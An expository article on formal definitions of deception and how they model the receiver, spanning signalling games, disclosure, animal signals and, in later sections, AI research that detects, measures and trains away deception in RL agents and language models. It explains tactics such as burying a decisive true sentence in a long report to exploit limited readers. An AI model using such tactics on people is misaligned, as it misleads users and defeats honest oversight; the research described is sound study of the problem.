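# Bounded receivers in formal definitions of deception

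## What a formal definition of deception asks of the receiver

A formal definition of deception is a precise rule for deciding whether a message deceives. In nearly all such definitions, a sender knows something and chooses a message, and a receiver gets the message, forms a belief and acts on it. Roughly, the message deceives if it leaves the receiver with worse beliefs, though definitions differ on what "worse" means and what to compare the beliefs with.

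*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) treats a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words, so one can identify a lie without knowing who is listening. Deception, however, depends on how the listener interprets the words. If a seller inflates every claim and every buyer discounts the claims correctly, the seller is lying but doesn't deceive anyone. A formal definition of deception therefore has to include a receiver model, meaning a rule that maps each message to the belief it produces.

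Formal definitions of deception usually assume an ideal Bayesian receiver, who reads the whole message, knows the sender's strategy and updates exactly by Bayes' rule. A bounded receiver is limited in what it can read, sample, compute or infer about the sender.

### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

The state is the fact the receiver wants to know. Before a message arrives, the receiver holds a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After the message, the receiver holds a posterior, which assigns revised probabilities to the same states.

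*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives an example in which a firm called Rayco wants to hire Sally, whose ability is either high or low. Sally knows which, and Rayco initially considers the two equally likely. To use some invented numbers, suppose Sally always claims high ability when she has it, and when her ability is low, she claims high ability half the time and admits the truth the other half. Out of 100 such applicants, all 50 with high ability claim it, and so do 25 of the 50 with low ability. Since 50 of these 75 claims are true, Rayco should raise its probability that Sally's ability is high from 1/2 to 2/3 when she says "my ability is high".

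Bayes' rule is the general form of this count. Write P(θ) for the prior probability of state θ, and σ(m | θ) for the probability that the sender sends message m in that state. The posterior is

μ(θ | m) = σ(m | θ) P(θ) / Σ σ(m | θ′) P(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the states θ′. The term σ is a fact about the sender, and the result depends heavily on it. If Rayco thought that Sally was always honest, the same words would take it to certainty. If it thought that she would claim high ability no matter what, the words would leave it at 1/2.

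The difference changes which job Rayco gives Sally. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Rayco earns 1 from putting a high-ability Sally in a demanding job, 3 from putting a low-ability Sally in an undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. If Rayco assigns probability p to high ability, it expects to earn p from the demanding job and 3(1 − p) from the undemanding one, so the demanding job is better only when p is above 3/4. At p = 2/3, Rayco gives her the undemanding job. A credulous receiver, who takes each message literally and ignores the sender's motives, would give her the demanding one.

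### Strategies and equilibrium

A sender's strategy specifies, for each state, the probability of sending each message. Rayco needed Sally's strategy to do the sum, but it is not obvious how a firm would learn it. Game theorists usually deal with this by assuming equilibrium. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the version Sobel uses, the sender's strategy is the best reply to the receiver's behaviour, the receiver's action is the best one given the receiver's beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the sender's actual strategy by Bayes' rule whenever the rule applies. (It does not apply to a message that the sender never sends, because the formula would then divide by zero.) The receiver is therefore assumed to have the sender's strategy right.

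In Farrell and Rabin's second example, Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability. Her half-honest strategy is then part of an equilibrium. Rayco allows for her false claims and gives her the undemanding job after either message, so she gains nothing by changing her message.

Even an ideal receiver can be deceived, because Bayes' rule keeps its beliefs right on average over many senders but not in every case. When a low-ability Sally claims high ability, Rayco's estimate of the probability that she has high ability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas an honest admission would have led Rayco to the correct belief. Sobel counts this as deception in equilibrium because he compares the belief a message induces with the beliefs that other available messages would have induced.

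### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

Models of communication differ in what the sender can say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into two families.

In cheap talk, the sender may send any message, true or false, and the message affects payoffs only through what the receiver does in response. Sally's claims about her ability are cheap talk. Such messages get their meaning only from the equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could just as well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided Rayco understood the code. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) notes that there is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

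How much information the sender can convey depends on how closely the two parties' interests agree. If Sally wants whichever job suits her, she can say what her ability is and Rayco can believe her. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), the founding paper on the subject, covers the case where interests partly agree. In Farrell and Rabin's retelling, Sally's ability is a number t and she would most like the firm to believe t + b, a slight exaggeration. The firm then can't rely on precise claims, because if it subtracts an amount c from whatever she says, she adds c. It may still be able to rely on vague ones, because if it distinguishes only a few broad bands of ability, the next band up may be a bigger exaggeration than she wants. In Sobel and Crawford's equilibria, the sender in effect reports only the interval that contains the truth.

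In verifiable disclosure, the sender may withhold information but may not lie. Lying might be ruled out because the law punishes false advertising, or because the buyer can check the claim afterwards, as with the number of oranges in a box. Formally, a message is a set of states that must contain the true one. Someone with a one-ounce diamond may say "My diamond weighs at least half an ounce" or may stay silent, which amounts to naming the set of all states. One has to look for deception by true statements in this second family, because every message in it must be true.

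### Unravelling

The best-known result in the field is that, in such a setting, a seller of poor goods gains nothing by keeping quiet if the receiver is fully rational. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and buyers do not. To put figures on the argument, suppose that every number is equally likely and that buyers pay in proportion to the number they expect.

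1. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would expect 50 apples in a box. A seller with more than 50 would do better to state the number.
2. Buyers can work this out, so they take silence to mean 50 apples or fewer, on average 25. Now every seller with more than 25 does better to speak.
3. The same reasoning pushes the average for a silent seller down to 12.5, then 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.5.
4. In the end only the seller of an empty box has no reason to speak, and buyers treat silence as a sign of an empty box.

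Economists call this unravelling, and it happens even when sellers make vague claims. Grossman argues that a seller who announces "at least six apples" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and earned more. If a seller discloses only that the quality is the third, sixth or seventh on a rising scale, the buyer concludes that it is the third.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman could always reveal everything, so in equilibrium his report never leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would. But both estimates, averaged over all the data he might hold, equal what the buyer expected at the start. Since one estimate is never below the other and their averages are equal, the two must be equal in every case that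 can occur. The salesman's report therefore conceals nothing that matters to the purchase.

Both men assumed that the seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost. Milgrom also assumed that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something, and he set aside equilibria in which the buyer resolves to ignore even a precise report. Above all, the buyer has to be suspicious. A credulous buyer who hears "at least six apples" rules out the numbers below six, averages the rest and pays for 53. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition among interested parties is not generally enough to bring out the relevant facts when the decision maker is unsophisticated, and may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed.

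### Causal graphs and interventions

Some definitions of deception use causal models instead of games, or combine the two. In a causal graph, each variable is a point and each direct influence is an arrow, so Sally's case has an arrow from her ability to her message and one from her message to Rayco's decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes an intervention as a deliberate change to a variable from outside the system, which differs from observing the variable. If someone hands Sally a script and makes her say "my ability is high", the intervention cuts the arrow from ability to message. An onlooker who knows about the script learns nothing about her ability from the message and stays at 50–50. Rayco still moves to 2/3 because it does not know about the script.

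A structural causal game adds several agents to such a graph, with decision variables for their choices and utility variables for their payoffs. The model doesn't fix the probabilities of a decision in advance. As *Discovering Agents* (2022) explains, it specifies only the information available at the time of the decision, represented by the arrows into it, and the agent then picks a rule for using that information. A modeller who draws an arrow from the message to the receiver's decision therefore assumes that the whole message reaches the receiver. If the modeller also requires the receiver's rule to be a best response to everyone else's, they assume that the receiver draws whatever inference the message supports.

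### The receiver's four tasks

An ideal receiver therefore does several jobs at once, and the later limits are easier to place if one separates them. The buyer who hears "at least six apples" has to:

1. take in the message, which means hearing the words and not missing "at least";
2. work out what it implies, namely that the box holds between six and 100 apples;
3. infer why this sender sent it, and so conclude that the number is exactly six;
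4. choose an action, here a price to offer.

No single paper lists all four tasks, but parts of the list have been published. Milgrom's equilibrium conditions separate the buyer's choice of how much to buy from the requirement that the buyer take the salesman's motives into account. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) comes closest to the full list. Its survey of why unravelling so often fails in real markets notes that it can fail if consumers do not pay attention to the available information, if attentive consumers do not understand it, or if consumers draw naive conclusions from a seller's silence. These failures correspond, in order, to the first three tasks. Bayes' rule combines the second and third tasks in one formula, which contains both the arithmetic and the sender's strategy σ, and this is perhaps why people seldom distinguish them.

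Each kind of bounded receiver is weak at one of these tasks. A receiver who reads or samples only part of a report falls short at the first, and one with little computing power falls short at the second. A receiver who reasons too little about the sender's motives fails at the third. A wrong causal model mainly impairs the fourth, predicting what each action would cause, but it can also impair the second.

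The choice of receiver matters when a sender puts one decisive true sentence deep inside a very long report. To an ideal receiver, the sentence rules out the same states on page 300 as it would on page one. Milgrom remarks that, without extra assumptions, the form of a signal is "theoretically irrelevant" to its ability to convey information. The ideal receiver finds the sentence, updates on it and ends up certain of the truth. By Sobel's definition, a message that leaves the receiver with accurate beliefs cannot be deceptive. So if the definition assumes an ideal receiver, the report is not deceptive, even if the sender meant to hide the sentence.

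The founders of the theory knew they had left this out. Grossman restricts his argument to facts that take almost no resources to communicate, and mentions a doctor who would have to put a patient through four years of medical school to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. Milgrom suggests limiting the players' abilities to transmit, receive or process information, and solves a case in which the buyer can assimilate only k of the salesman's N facts. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This buyer is a calibrated receiver, who may take in little but updates correctly on what it sees and how it came to see it. But Milgrom models the limit by capping the length of the report, so the salesman can omit a bad fact but can't hide it in a long report.

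## Game-theoretic definitions and the beliefs they assume

Sobel's definition of deception applies to whatever beliefs the receiver has, however the receiver formed them, so it does not itself require an ideal receiver. It covers a reader who gives up long before page 300 as well as one who finishes.

### Sobel's definition

Sobel starts from a rule μ that assigns a belief μ(· | m) to each message m, where a belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state. Calling a message deceptive whenever it leaves the receiver less than certain of the truth would be far too broad, and requiring the receiver to rule out the truth altogether would be too narrow, because a message rarely leads anyone but an extremely naive receiver to do that.

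He therefore compares messages with each other. Message m is deceptive in state θ if the sender had another message n, with μ(θ | n) > 0, for which

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives the true state no weight. In words, the belief that m produces is the belief that n would have produced, with some falsehood mixed in. The condition μ(θ | n) > 0 lets the sender off when no message could make the receiver think that θ is possible.

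Suppose a used car has a faulty engine, and the buyer wonders whether the fault is in the engine, gearbox or brakes. The seller could send a message that leaves the buyer's probabilities at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but he sends one that leaves them at 1/4, 5/8 and 1/8. The second belief is an equal mixture of the first, better belief and certainty that the gearbox is faulty, so the message he sends is deceptive.

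Strong deception is a narrower notion. Here the better belief has to be a mixture of the worse one and the truth:

μ(· | n) = p μ(· | m) + (1 − p) I(· | θ),

where I(· | θ) gives the true state probability 1, and the two messages produce different beliefs. The seller's message fails this test because it also changed the odds between gearbox and brakes, from even to five to one. If it had left the buyer at 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8, it would have been strongly deceptive. With only two states there is only one false state, so the two notions coincide.

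Sobel's example of deception in equilibrium has two states, 0 and 1, and two messages, A and B. The sender always sends B in state 1, but sometimes sends A and sometimes B in state 0. A receiver who knows this is certain of state 0 after A and unsure after B, so sending B in state 0 is strongly deceptive. Farrell and Rabin's half-honest Sally follows the same pattern. When her false claim of high ability is compared with an honest admission of low ability, p is 1/3 and ρ is certainty that her ability is high.

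### Whose beliefs go into the formula

Sobel calls a belief "rational" if it follows from the prior and the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule, but he does not require deceptive messages to produce rational beliefs. His definition of deception depends on the beliefs the sender expects to induce, even when sender and receiver start from different priors. Sobel accepts that, in that case, a sender who intends to deceive may not succeed.

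This allows any model of the receiver, and the choice of model can change whether a message counts as deceptive. Grossman's seller, for example, has exactly six apples and truthfully announces "at least six". The message is not deceptive if he expects a suspicious buyer, who will infer the exact number, but it is deceptive if he expects a credulous one, because "exactly six" would have informed that buyer much better.

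If the receiver's belief is the same after every message, no message is deceptive, however wrong the belief is. Sobel regards this as essential to any notion of deception, since the sender is not responsible for an error that nothing he says can affect. Oddly, this means that a company cannot deceive customers through its terms of service if they never open them. It could deceive them only through something they do see, such as an advertisement.

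Partial reading gets its formal place in an extension of the model, in which the receiver may hear a different message from the one sent. Write ν(m′ | m) for the probability that the receiver observes m′ when the sender sends m. The belief that counts is then the average

Σ μ(θ | m′) ν(m′ | m),

where the sum runs over everything the receiver might observe. Sobel has in mind noise, differences of dialect and a military model by Hendricks and McAfee, in which a defender gets only a rough signal of where the attacker has put its forces. But m′ could equally well be the part of a report that someone happens to read.

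As an example with invented numbers, suppose a product is faulty and the buyer's prior probability of a fault is 1/2. A 300-page report states the fault in one sentence. One buyer in ten finds the sentence and becomes certain, and the rest stay at 1/2, so the average belief in the fault is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A one-line letter stating the fault would have raised the average to 1, so the report is deceptive. It would not be deceptive if every buyer were an ideal reader, because they would all find the sentence.

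### The prior or another message

Whether the report counts as deceptive also depends on the benchmark. If the induced belief is compared with the prior, the report is not deceptive, because 0.55 is closer to the truth than 0.5. Sobel considers this alternative and gives two reasons against it. First, a message could count as deceptive even though it had no influence, if the receiver holds some fixed belief that is worse than the prior. Second, the sender sometimes could not avoid deceiving, because every available message would leave the receiver with a belief worse than the prior. Under Sobel's own benchmark, a sender with a finite set of messages always has a strategy that isn't deceptive.

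Neither problem can arise with an ideal Bayesian receiver. If such a receiver learns nothing from the messages, its belief stays at the prior. And because its beliefs average out to the prior, at least one message in each state must leave it thinking the truth is no less likely than before. Sobel's objections therefore apply only when the receiver is bounded in some way. For example, a buyer might distrust car dealers so much that anything a dealer says, or fails to say, makes the buyer less inclined to think the car is sound. Under the prior benchmark, a dealer with a sound car deceives this buyer whatever he does, but under Sobel's benchmark he does not deceive the buyer if he picks the message that lowers the buyer's confidence least.

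A drawback of comparing messages is that whether a message counts as deceptive depends on what else the sender could have said. Partial disclosure is deceptive whenever full disclosure was feasible, even if the receiver has learned a good deal. Many people would call that withholding information and keep the word "deception" for something worse. The two benchmarks overlap if the receiver treats silence as uninformative. Silence then leaves the prior unchanged, so any message that moves the receiver's belief further from the truth than the prior is also deceptive by Sobel's test. A buyer who reasons as in the unravelling argument does not treat silence as uninformative.

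### Lies, deception and damage

Sobel defines lying, deception and damage separately, following the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker says, how the audience takes it and what happens as a result. Damage depends on what the receiver does. A message is damaging in a given state if another available message would have led the receiver to an action with a higher payoff for the receiver in that state.

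Sally's false claim is a lie and a deception, but it does no damage, because Rayco would give her the undemanding job even if she admitted her low ability. The seller who says "at least six apples" to a credulous buyer damages the buyer without lying. A doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis may deceive a patient and spare them pain. The US Federal Trade Commission's definition of deception, by contrast, requires a material effect on the consumer.

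Sobel proved two results in his original paper on when deception and damage go together, and *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel 2023) extended them to a family of results. Each result pairs a notion of "further from the truth" with a class of receiver preferences. One belief is more deceptive than another, by that notion, exactly when no receiver in the class does better holding it and some do worse.

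| Notion of deception | What the worse belief looks like | Class of receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | It gives the truth less weight and keeps the odds between the false states | All receivers |
| Proportional (the main definition above) | It is the better belief with some falsehood mixed in | Receivers with one right action for each state, who earn nothing from the others |
| Binary-action | It gives less probability to the side, accept or reject, that is actually right | Receivers who accept or reject a proposal |
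| Monotone | It is strongly deceptive or, if the true state is the lowest one considered possible, it exaggerates more (and the reverse for the highest) | Receivers who choose an amount, with states in a natural order |

Sobel suggests choosing the notion of deception to fit the receiver's decision. The binary-action version suits a consumer deciding whether to buy, the proportional version suits one deciding which product to buy, and the monotone version suits one deciding how much to buy. Strong deception is the conservative choice when one knows nothing about the receiver's preferences.

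All of these results assume that the receiver chooses the best action given its beliefs. The argument for the strong deception result relies on this assumption. Suppose that a more truthful belief made the receiver switch to an action that was worse in the true state. The receiver would switch only if the new action did better, on average, in the false states. But the less truthful belief gives those states more weight, so the new action would have looked even better under it, and the receiver would have chosen it already.

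This argument fails when someone acts badly on accurate beliefs. Suppose a farmer has acidic soil, which needs lime, but thinks that lime is for alkaline soil. An honest soil test leads the farmer not to spread lime, and the crop fails, so the test does harm without being deceptive. A false report that the soil is alkaline is strongly deceptive, but it leads the farmer to spread lime, and the crop does well.

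A subtler failure occurs with partial reading, even if every reader acts sensibly. Sobel remarks that the analysis of damage carries over to imperfectly heard messages without change. The definition of damage does carry over, but its link with deception may not hold, because readers act on their own beliefs, not on the average belief. Suppose a car is faulty, and buyers refuse it only if they put the probability of a fault above 0.7. A long report leaves half its readers at 0.9 and the other half, who missed the relevant passage, at 0.1, so the average is 0.5. A vague summary would have left everyone at 0.6. The long report is deceptive by the averaged beliefs, yet half its readers refuse the car, while everyone who reads the summary buys it.

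### Deception as false belief

In Sobel's framework an ideal receiver can be deceived, as Rayco is. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, instead define deception as inducing false beliefs by communication and exploiting them to one's own advantage. They hold that equilibrium in the usual sense excludes such beliefs, so only a receiver who falls short of equilibrium reasoning can be deceived. They distinguish deception from bluffing in poker, where the opponent's belief is imprecise but not incorrect. Rayco's belief is not false by this standard, because its probability of 2/3 is exactly right for applicants who make Sally's claim.

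Their model has such receivers in it. A financial analyst, say, knows the value x of a stock and would like the market to respond as if it were x + b. A fraction α of investors is credulous and takes the analyst's figure literally. The others know the analyst's strategy and work back from the figure to the truth. The analyst cares about the average response. In the simplest version, the analyst announces

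m = x + b/α.

For example, if the stock is worth 100, a quarter of investors are credulous, and the analyst wants an average response of 105, then the analyst announces 120. Credulous investors believe 120 and the rest correctly infer 100, so the average is 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 100 = 105. When fewer investors are credulous, the analyst exaggerates more, because each credulous investor's error must be larger to move the average by the same amount. This assumes there is no upper limit on the values the analyst can announce.

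The same announcement is thus deceptive towards one investor and not towards another, and Sobel agrees on this point. Credulous investors also change the case for regulation. If every investor is ideal, a bank's conflict of interest only makes its research less informative, so the bank has reason to separate its analysts from its investment bankers. If some investors are credulous, the bank can profit from the conflict, which Kartik and colleagues see as a possible reason to make the separation compulsory.

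They also consider a sender who faces a single receiver of unknown type. In that version, the receiver need not be naive, as long as the sender thinks the receiver might be. In Crawford's model and in Ettinger and Jehiel's, deception likewise arises because players misjudge how others behave.

### Signals, with or without minds

Philosophers of biology want a definition that also covers fireflies, which have few if any intentions. Brian Skyrms proposed an influential one in *Signals* (2010), which Fallis and Lewis quote and criticize in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is deception if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

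In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) measure the information that signal m carries about state q as log₂(P(q | m)/P(q)), which is positive if the signal makes the state more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. A signal misinforms if this value is negative for the true state or positive for some false state. They therefore compare beliefs with the prior, but they compare payoffs with what each party would have got if the receiver had known the state.

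Fallis and Lewis test this on an imaginary species. Its females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, with equal probability, and a male has to choose whether to meet one on land, in the water or on the beach. Terrestrial and amphibious females both do best on the beach, so they send the same signal, and aquatic females send another. After the shared signal, the male's probabilities change from 1/3 for each type to 1/2 for terrestrial, 1/2 for amphibious and 0 for aquatic, and he goes to the beach. If the female is amphibious, her signal meets all of Skyrms's conditions, because it raises the probability that she is terrestrial, she gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10.

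But Fallis and Lewis argue that nobody has misled the male. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. Your probabilities also go from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. One of the false possibilities has become more likely, even though you have learned something.

In their amended version, a signal is misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. The sender must also benefit, and the benefit must explain why the signal is not accidental, for instance because the signal is part of an equilibrium or because evolution favours it. They drop the requirement that the receiver be worse off, which would exclude white lies. Deception is still possible in equilibrium. Suppose terrestrial females send one signal seven times in nine and a second signal otherwise, and amphibious females do the reverse. An amphibious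 female who sends the first signal then lowers the probability of the truth from 1/3 to 2/9. The male goes to the beach regardless, so she has no reason to change her signal.

Throughout, Fallis and Lewis assume a receiver whose strategy is the best response to the sender's. Evolution or learning could produce this behaviour, so the receiver needn't reason its way to it. They say the assumption is not essential, and they make it so that their examples won't depend on an ignorant or irrational receiver.

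It matters a lot in the standard example of animal deception, though. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online essay, works through a simplified case. Before any flash, a male gives probability 1/3 to a mate, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. When the first predator copies the signal, males still take it as proof of a mate, so the probability they give to a predator falls to 0. Once the males have adapted, they take a flash to mean a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. Whichever one sent the flash, the male now gives it a higher probability than he did before the flash, so the signal is no longer misleading, even though the predator behaves as it did before. Fallis and Lewis accept this conclusion but grant that the signal still seems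 deceptive.

A reader's comment on the essay gives a harder case. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west, and knows that two-thirds of witnesses tell the truth and the rest name the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the seeker walks the wrong way.

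Whether the witness has misled the seeker depends on the measure of accuracy. A logarithmic measure uses only the probability of the true state, so by that measure the seeker's belief has become more accurate. The Brier rule adds up the squared errors over all the states, and the total rises from 0.75 to about 0.89, so by that rule the belief has become less accurate. Fallis and Lewis leave the choice of measure open because it makes no difference in their own examples. Sobel's test does not use a measure of accuracy. The witness could have said "north", and the seeker would then have assigned probability 2/3 to north and 1/3 to south. The seeker's actual belief is an equal mixture of that belief and certainty about south, so the message is deceptive by Sobel's test.

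### Receivers who know only the average sender

The seeker knows how witnesses behave in general but cannot tell which kind this one is. Gregory McWhirter's *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) defines deception for a receiver in this position. According to Fallis and Lewis, McWhirter's receiver knows how the average member of the population uses a signal and responds as well as possible to that average use. A sender misuses the signal if someone who knew that sender's own strategy would, after the same signal, give the true state a higher probability than the receiver does and some false state a lower one. The misuse is deception if it benefits the sender.

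Suppose Rayco sees many applicants who on average behave like half-honest Sally, and one who claims high ability no matter what. After this applicant's claim, Rayco's belief that the applicant has high ability rises to 2/3, as it does after anyone's. Rayco calculates this correctly and lacks only knowledge of the applicant's own habits. If it had known them, its belief would have stayed at 1/2. The claim is therefore misuse when the applicant's ability is low. The benchmark is the belief that the same message would have produced in a better-informed receiver, not the prior or the belief after another message.

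This gap disappears if all the applicants are alike. Artiga and Paternotte report McWhirter's claim that no behaviour can be deceptive in a uniform population. A population of identical half-honest Sallys would then contain no deceivers, whereas by Sobel's definition every false claim in it is deceptive. In the dissertation *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter nevertheless holds that universal deception is possible in equilibrium. Presumably the senders in such an equilibrium must differ from one another.

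Fallis and Lewis object that misuse is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. It isn't necessary because their amphibious females who sometimes send the terrestrial signal can all follow the same strategy and still mislead. To see why it isn't sufficient, suppose the population's use of a signal moves the receiver's probabilities for three states from 1/3 each to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. A rogue sends the signal in the first two states and never in the third. When the first state is true, the signal counts as misuse, because a receiver who knew the rogue's strategy would have raised that state's probability to 1/2. But the receiver has still moved closer to the truth, and Fallis and Lewis think it a stretch to call that deception.

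None of these definitions limits what the receiver can perceive, although Sobel's extension allows for such limits. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) addresses perception directly. In their account, a trait is deceptive if its function is to cause the same state in the receiver that some other thing would have caused, but with false content, by partly copying that thing. How good the copy has to be depends on the receiver and how carefully it looks. The spider-tailed viper's tail only broadly resembles a spider and would not pass close inspection, but it is good enough to lure birds.

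## Causal and machine-learning definitions and the receiver inside them

The game-theoretic definitions take the receiver's belief as given, usually as a list of probabilities. Researchers can't read these probabilities directly from a real person or a trained neural network, so those who want to test AI systems for deception have defined belief by what the receiver does, or have put a model in the receiver's place and used its answers as the receiver's beliefs.

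### Deception in structural causal games

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition that Ward had developed with other colleagues for structural causal games. A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition φ if:

1. the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision;
2. the receiver believes φ, and φ is false;
3. the sender does not believe φ.

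The definition describes belief and intention in terms of behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. Roughly, a sender intends an outcome if it would be content to switch to some other policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

Their main example is a war game. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The receiver sees the move but not the strength, and decides whether to attack. The receiver earns 1 for attacking a weak sender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The sender earns 2 if the receiver does not attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

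In equilibrium the sender always defends, and the receiver attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak sender earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, because a retreat leads to an attack. The receiver learns nothing from seeing a defence, so it expects 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking.

Suppose the sender is weak, and let φ be "the sender is strong". The receiver holds back, as it would have done on observing strength, and it would have attacked on observing weakness. It therefore believes φ, which is false. The sender intends the receiver to hold back, because if the receiver were guaranteed to do so, the sender would prefer the honest policy of retreating when weak, which would then earn it 3. The third condition is that the sender does not believe it is strong. Sahbane and colleagues mistakenly write that the sender does not believe it is weak. Both statements are true under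 their test, because this sender defends whatever its strength and so has no belief about its strength.

The receiver in this example is an ideal Bayesian, and its probability of 0.9 is correct for senders who always defend. The behavioural test counts 0.9, like any probability above 1/2, as belief. If the benchmark were the prior, the move would not be deceptive, because the receiver's belief has not changed. Sobel's comparison with other messages gives the same result as the causal definition, provided a retreat would have convinced the receiver that the sender was weak.

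### Limited receivers in the war game

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into an algorithm that checks every possible setting of the game for one in which all three conditions hold. They used it as a "shield" during training, so that the sender could adopt a higher-reward policy only if the algorithm found no deception. They compared this with cutting the arrow from the sender's move to the receiver's decision during training. Both methods produced the best honest policy in the war game. In a second game, the sender reports a number and gains from a false report one time in ten. There, cutting the arrow left the sender with no reason to report anything useful, but the shielded sender learned to report honestly.

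The check takes the receiver's policy as an input, and in these experiments that policy is fixed at equilibrium. The stated reason is that the sender seldom gains from deceiving, so the receiver does best to keep believing it. However, the definition works with any policy, so one can also apply it to a bounded receiver.

Suppose the receiver notices the sender's move with probability q, and otherwise relies on its prior and holds back. A weak sender still earns 2 by defending, but now earns 1 + 2(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, by retreating. If q is below 1/2, retreating earns more, so the honest policy is also the best one for the sender. Deception therefore benefits the sender in this game only if the receiver notices the move more than half the time. If q is zero, the sender cannot cause the receiver's decision and so cannot deceive it, which agrees with Sobel's treatment of messages that nobody reads.

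A receiver that sees everything but understands little raises a different problem, because the belief test is based on what the receiver would do if it observed the proposition directly. Suppose a seller gives a buyer a printout with a fault code that means the car's engine is failing. The buyer can't read fault codes and buys the car. The buyer would also have bought the car after observing that the engine was sound, but not after observing that it was failing. By the test, the buyer falsely believes that the engine is sound. If the seller chose the printout over plain words in order to make the sale, this is deception. The test gives a sensible answer because it doesn't require the buyer to work out what the code means.

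But take the proposition "the printout does not contain that code". The buyer would behave in the same way whether this was true or false, so the buyer has no belief about it and nobody can deceive them about it. To a mechanic, the two propositions amount to the same thing. The verdict for a limited receiver thus depends on which proposition one asks about, and the test presupposes that the receiver could act on the proposition if someone handed it over. (A receiver with a mistaken causal graph needs a richer model, in which each agent has a graph of its own.)

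### A definition without intention

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, drop intention and define deception by its effects, as biologists do with animal signals. A sender emits a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts. The signal is deceptive if:

1. the action brings the sender an actual or potential gain;
2. the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, "under some bounded rationality or decision model";
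3. the belief is out of line with what the sender believes.

Bounded rationality appears only in the second condition, which concerns the step from belief to action. The definition doesn't specify how the receiver forms the belief from the signal. It therefore covers receivers who skim or misunderstand, but it doesn't distinguish a misleading signal from a careless reading of an honest one. If a seller prints "not waterproof" on a box, and a hurried customer misses the "not" and buys the watch, all three conditions hold.

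The survey by Chen and colleagues also gives three signs that a signal is strategic rather than accidental. The signal becomes more likely as it becomes more profitable, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably influences what the receiver believes and does. A seller who moved a warning into small print after finding that small print sold more watches would show the first sign, while one who printed the same warning regardless of sales would not.

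The third condition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's belief instead of with the truth. A seller who wrongly thinks a watch leaks but advertises it as waterproof deceives the customer, even if the customer ends up believing something true.

Some game-theoretic accounts of deception do not presume full rationality. Kartik and colleagues' model contains credulous investors, and Sobel's definition allows for whatever beliefs the receiver forms. Chen and colleagues' objection that game-theoretic accounts presume full rationality is therefore too sweeping.

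### Measuring the listener's beliefs

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) specifies how the receiver forms beliefs. The listener assigns a probability to each of several yes-or-no facts and updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that anything the speaker states is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. If the listener gives a house an even chance of having a garage, and the seller says that it has one, the probability rises to 1 − ε. This listener applies Bayes' rule correctly but is credulous, because its assumption about the speaker's strategy is wrong whenever the speaker has a motive to lie. The model also gives the listener no reason to treat silence as bad news, so unravelling can't begin.

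Their measure, belief misalignment, is

R = (‖f − bₙ‖ − ‖f − b₀‖) / n.

Here f lists the true answers as zeros and ones, b₀ and bₙ are the listener's probabilities before the conversation and after the speaker's last utterance, the n-th, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and the buyer initially assigns probability 1/2 to each of "it is large" and "it has a garage". The initial distance from the truth is 1. If the seller says only that there is a garage, and ε is 0.05, the distance becomes 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45, so R is 0.45. If the seller had stated both facts correctly in one utterance, R would have been −0.9.

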